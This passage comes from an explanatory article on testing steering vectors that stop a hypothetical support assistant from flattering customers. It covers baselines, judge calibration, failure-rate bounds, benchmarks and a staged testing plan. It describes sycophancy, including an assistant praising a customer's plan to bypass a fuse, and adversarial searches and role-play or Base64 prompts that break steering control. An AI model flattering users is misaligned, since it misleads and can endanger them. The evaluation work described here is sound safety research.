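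The tuning set must also be large enough to distinguish between strengths. Xu and colleagues chose strengths on separate questions, but had only five for each behaviour, so one odd answer could decide the choice. *FaithSteer-BENCH* tunes on several datasets with the same goal and ranks each strength by a fixed quantile of its scores across them. With a low quantile, a strength must score well on most of the datasets to rank highly. When two strengths nearly tie, the benchmark chooses the one whose neighbouring strengths also score well.

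For the support assistant, the engineer would choose the control strength that produces the least flattery while losing no more than two points of correctness.

### Include simpler ways to get the same result

The vector's score means little without the scores of cheaper alternatives on the same conversations:

- *No control* shows how often the assistant flatters anyway.
- *A plain instruction* not to flatter is easy to try, and instructions have often matched or beaten specialised controllers.
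- *Best of five* samples five answers and returns the one that a classifier likes best. The final judge must be a different one.
- *A phrase filter* blocks expressions such as "great question". If it does as well as the vector, the vector may have changed little more than the assistant's vocabulary.
- *Random pushes* disturb the model as much as the vector does, but in random directions.

Random vectors can work surprisingly well. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) steered models that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. In several conditions, the chosen vector's effect was not clearly different from the effects of 20 random vectors of the same length. When testing the assistant, the engineer should match the random vectors to the chosen one by their effect on unrelated text, not by length.

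The number of random pushes limits what the comparison can show. If k of B random pushes do at least as well as the vector, the p-value is

(k + 1) / (B + 1)

With 20 pushes, the p-value cannot fall below 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. Luo and colleagues first tried 100 pushes of each of three kinds. After correction for three comparisons, the smallest possible p-value was 3/101, or about 3 per cent. Even a perfect vector could not have met their 1 per cent threshold, so they increased the number of pushes to 320 of each kind.

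### Score whole conversations, turn by turn

Each answer should run until the model stops or reaches a limit that customers would also face. With a lower limit, the evaluation again tests only how answers begin. In their experiment with human raters, Luo and colleagues limited written answers to 64 tokens, and nearly every answer reached that limit.

Another language model can play the customer for ten turns. To test whether control fades, the engineer can script a request that is likely to make the assistant slip, such as a request for praise, and randomly place it early in some conversations and late in others. Because the request is the same, a harder question cannot explain why control holds on turn two but fails on turn nine. The report should give the success rate at each turn and the share of conversations with no slips.

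The evaluation should also count conversations that the vector made worse, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* counts inputs that move the wrong way. In free text, one flattering answer may be due to chance, so the engineer would need several samples per opening, with and without the vector.

Side effects need the same treatment at every strength. The next table shows invented results as percentages of conversations.

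| Condition | Free of flattery | Fully correct help | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 70% | 90% | 64% |
| Plain instruction | 88% | 90% | 80% |
| Vector, strength 1 | 80% | 90% | 73% |
| Vector, strength 2 | 90% | 87% | 79% |
| Vector, strength 3 | 97% | 70% | 68% |

The vector at strength 3 is easily the best option if flattery is the only measure. If the company also wants correct help, the instruction is better, and the vector at strength 2 is nearly as good. Real results often show a similar tradeoff. When Xu and colleagues increased the strength, their models generally expressed the target more clearly, but beyond a certain range the models followed the question less well and wrote less fluently.

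### Calibrate the judge on every condition

A language model can label thousands of conversations for flattery, but its labels contain unknown errors, and its instructions alone can change the result. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a set of answers fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" among the worked examples shown to the judge. A surplus of "yes" pushed the judge's acceptance rate 29.5 percentage points away from human consensus on one benchmark and 19.5 on another. An equal surplus of "no" did little harm. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging the results over at least four sets of them. Balancing removed the inflation but didn't make the judge reliable on single answers.

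A controller can change the judge's error rates, so people have to label a random sample of conversations from every condition, meaning each controller at each strength and each baseline. The labellers should see the conversations in mixed order, without knowing which condition produced them or how the judge labelled them. Gao and colleagues came close to this with a human check of 180 of 918 automatically scored answers.

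Let J be 1 if the judge calls a conversation free of flattery and 0 if not, and let H be the same for people. The corrected estimate is

(average of J over all outputs) + (average of H − J over the labelled outputs)

Suppose the judge passes 94 per cent of 10,000 conversations, and people also label 300 of them. In 12 per cent of those 300, the judge passed a conversation that people failed, and in 3 per cent it failed one that people passed. The average of H − J is 3 − 12 = −9 percentage points. Adding this to 94 per cent gives an estimate of 85 per cent, far below the company's target.

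*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* calls this method prediction-powered inference and derives its variance. With n judged outputs, m labelled ones, a judge's average p, a disagreement rate d and a correction b, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m )

The margin of error here is 1.96 · √(0.0564/10,000 + 0.1419/300), or 4.3 points. The 300 human labels alone would give 85 per cent with a margin of 4.0 points, so adding the 10,000 automatic labels made the estimate slightly less precise. The judge is poor, though you can't tell from its 94 per cent figure. People found flattery in 15 per cent of the labelled conversations, and the judge caught only a fifth of those.

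The same paper describes a version that gives the judge less weight. In this example the best weight is about 0.36, which reduces the margin to 3.9 points, the same as about 320 human labels would give without the judge. A better judge would reduce it much further. If the judge and people disagreed on only 4 per cent of conversations, equally in both directions, the margin would be 2.4 points, which would take about 870 human labels to match without the judge.

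The Rogan–Gladen formula, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, also gives 85 per cent here, but with a margin of about 16 points. *Efficient Inference* proves that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* still favours Rogan–Gladen because prediction-powered inference can be biased when the labelled texts come from a different mix than the tested ones. The engineer can avoid this bias by drawing the labelled sample at random from each condition's own output, and can then use prediction-powered inference for its greater precision.

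### What an automatic label is worth

In *Do NOT Classify and Count*, Saaro, von Däniken and colleagues (2026) measured how much classifier labels add to a few human labels when evaluating controlled generation. They asked three language models to write 10,000 very short stories each, with a given title and a positive, neutral or negative tone. Two researchers labelled 100 stories per model, and three classifiers labelled every story. The classifiers were a small sentiment model, which was the weakest, and two prompted language models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and GPT-5.

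The table shows the percentage of stories with the requested tone. The last column shows how many human labels GPT-5's roughly 9,900 labels on the remaining stories are worth.

| Story writer | People | Small classifier | Llama 3.2 | GPT-5 | Value of GPT-5's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 87% | 60.9% | 72.0% | 79.7% | 104 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 80% | 63.5% | 71.7% | 74.3% | 91 |
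| Mistral, 7B | 76% | 59.9% | 70.5% | 74.6% | 87 |

All the classifiers gave lower scores than people did. For GPT-5, the total scores leave some doubt about this, because a score from 100 human labels has a margin of error of 7 to 8 points. Comparing labels story by story gives clearer evidence, because among the 100 Llama 3.3 stories that both GPT-5 and people labelled, GPT-5 rejected 12 that people accepted and accepted none that people rejected.

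The small classifier's 10,000 labels also implied with near certainty that Llama 2 was better than Llama 3.3, while the human labels gave an 85 per cent probability that Llama 3.3 was better.

The proposed method treats three quantities as unknown: the true success rate p, the share t of successes that the classifier recognises, and the share f of failures that it wrongly passes. The human labels give each one a probability distribution. If people accept s of B stories, for instance, p starts with a Beta(s + 1, B − s + 1) distribution, which is centred near s/B and narrows as B grows. On the other stories, the classifier should pass a share

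t · p + f · (1 − p)

Bayes' rule then combines the distributions estimated from human labels with the number of stories the classifier passed. Because t and f remain uncertain, even thousands of automatic labels won't make the estimate of p look more precise than it is.

To value those labels, Saaro and colleagues take the mean μ and variance σ² of the resulting distribution of p and calculate its effective number of labels:

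μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1

Subtracting the 100 human labels leaves the classifier's contribution. A GPT-5 label was worth about a hundredth of a human one. The small classifier's labels for each story writer were together worth only 28 to 59 human labels. In a parallel experiment with images, one classifier's labels for one generator were worth −33 human labels, so adding them left more uncertainty than using the human labels alone.

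More human labels make the automatic labels more useful, because the classifier's error rates can be estimated more precisely. In a simulation with 500 human labels and a classifier as accurate as GPT-5, the automatic labels were worth about 480 human ones. Doubling the human sample can therefore help more than the extra human labels would on their own.

Even on these simple tasks, the human labels were uncertain. The two researchers initially disagreed on 43 of the 300 stories and settled these by discussion. GPT-5's labels differed from their final verdicts on success for 34 stories. Some of its apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous stories. People may disagree at least as much about what counts as flattery. Using two labellers and written examples of borderline cases would show how much they differ.

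Saaro and colleagues conclude that a classifier needs separate calibration for each model. GPT-5's error counts differed too little between the three story writers to prove this, but a controller might change the error counts much more, and separate samples guard against that.

### When a single failure matters

A success rate of 99.9 per cent may not be safe enough, because an assistant with 100,000 conversations a month would still fail in 100 of them. Most flattery is merely annoying, but a single failure could start a fire if the assistant praises a customer's plan to bypass a fuse.

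A sample without failures only limits how common they can be. If each independent trial fails with probability q, the chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest q that a clean result leaves plausible at the 95 per cent level:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of n independent conversations fails, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, where the 3 comes from −ln 0.05, or 2.996. After 300 conversations without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, and after 3,000 it could be as high as 0.1 per cent. Ten conversations from the same opening do not count as ten independent trials.

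The bound also assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it detects only a share r of them, the upper limit after n conversations with no flags is about 3/(r · n). The judge in the example caught a fifth of the flattery, so if it flagged none of 300 conversations, the failure rate could still plausibly be 5 per cent.

Averages can also hide a serious weakness under particular conditions, so *FaithSteer-BENCH* bases its robustness verdict on the worst condition. When the benchmark changed the prompts given to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the steering method ITI kept 98 per cent of its control over refusal on average, but 65 per cent under the worst change. A role-playing prompt raised the score, which offset much of the loss from Base64 encoding.

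Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures. If one opening in 10,000 reliably leads to dangerous flattery, a random sample of 3,000 openings has a 74 per cent chance of missing all such openings. Testers can find them faster with a deliberate search, in which they or a language model start from the conversations that came closest to failure, write variations, run them, and continue from the worst results. They might discover, for example, that the assistant gives in when customers say they are engineers.

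A search for failures can show that a failure is possible and what triggers it, but not how often it will happen in use. Testers should therefore report its results separately from the random sample's failure rate. If the search finds nothing, that is weak reassurance unless they also report how many conversations they tried and what method they used. They can check the method by testing whether it finds a known weakness in a controller.

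### What current benchmarks cover

Several steering benchmarks from 2026 already use parts of this design, including SteerEval, by Xu and colleagues, and SteerScope, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues used to measure side effects.

| | SteerEval | *FaithSteer-BENCH* | SteerScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output used to score control | One free answer | A choice between listed answers | One free answer |
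| Choice of strength | Separate questions | Separate data | Full range for side effects; one strength for other tests, chosen on evaluation prompts |
| Side effects | Relevance and fluency | General ability | Eleven scores, including safety and bias |
| Changed conditions | Broader and narrower targets | Roles, templates, encoding, translation | Four other languages |
| Written instruction as a baseline | Yes | No | Yes |

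Unlike the other evaluations, SteerEval tests how control changes as the request becomes more specific. It has 72 targets at three levels: a general aim such as enthusiasm, a manner such as celebratory emphasis, and a particular word such as "hooray". On Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, the overall score for DiffMean, a steering vector method, fell from about 3 out of 4 at the broadest level to 0.1 at the narrowest, while the score for a written instruction stayed at about 3. An engineer who wants to ban particular phrases should therefore not rely on a vector just because it can control general tone.

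None of the three benchmarks tests control over several turns. Xu and colleagues list this among their limitations and say that readers should treat their judge's scores as approximate. *FaithSteer-BENCH* uses multiple choice, so it needs no judge, but good scores there may not carry over to free text. Yang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that using the evaluation prompts to choose a strength may make some of their results optimistic.

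Other benchmarks go deeper into one area. According to Yang, Jiang and colleagues, SteeringSafety examines nine aspects of safety, and CLaS-Bench covers 32 languages. Luo and colleagues use both matched random pushes and three human raters. They set a minimum accuracy for their automatic judge in advance, and the judge fell below it, so they based their main conclusions about written answers on the human ratings. They focus on one behaviour, which suggests that testing every behaviour this carefully would take a lot of effort.

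### Keeping the cost down with stages

Human labelling takes the most time. Suppose the engineer tests each vector at three strengths, adds a set of random pushes, and collects 300 human labels for each of these four conditions. At two minutes per conversation, one labeller would need 40 hours per vector. Labelling the other four baselines takes another 40 hours, but only has to be done once because all the vectors share them. Testing 20 candidate vectors would therefore take 840 hours of labelling.

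Testing in stages reduces the work:

1. Run a short-continuation test on every candidate, with neutral and opposed prompts, and discard those that barely differ from the uncontrolled model.
2. Generate full answers and a few conversations for the rest. Use the automatic judge and about 50 human labels per candidate, and discard those that damage the help or clearly lose to a plain instruction.
3. Run the full evaluation on new conversations, with human labels for every condition and a search for failures.

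In the earlier hypothetical example, 20 per cent of controllers would work in use, and the short test passes 95 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the others. About 13 of the 20 candidates would reach the second stage. If that stage passed 90 per cent of the working controllers and 20 per cent of the rest, about five would reach the third. Labelling would take roughly 260 hours instead of 840, but the first two stages would discard about one working controller in seven.

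Some results can stay comparable across papers even when each evaluation is tailored to a different company's customers. The first stage can use an established set of prompts and a fixed version of the judge, so its scores remain comparable with earlier ones from the same judge. In the final stage, researchers can compare each controller's gain over the same uncontrolled model and the same written instruction. Publishing the outputs and human labels lets others rescore the outputs with a new judge. Support logs may be too private to publish, but a company can at least describe how it drew the sample and release a synthetic set made in the same way.

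Developers can also overfit to any fixed set of prompts without training on it. Suppose 20 vectors all have a true success rate of 85 per cent, and each measurement has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The best of the 20 scores will be about 89 per cent on average, by chance. Testing the top-scoring vector on new conversations removes this bias. Developers can reuse prompts that exposed old failures to check that a repair still works, but they also need to search the repaired controller for new failures.

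The short screening test itself needs checking, because it may reject controllers that would have worked in long conversations. The engineer can pick a few rejected candidates at random and put them through the full evaluation. Over many projects, the results for these candidates would show how many good controllers the short test rejects, and failures among the candidates that passed would show how often it passes bad ones.
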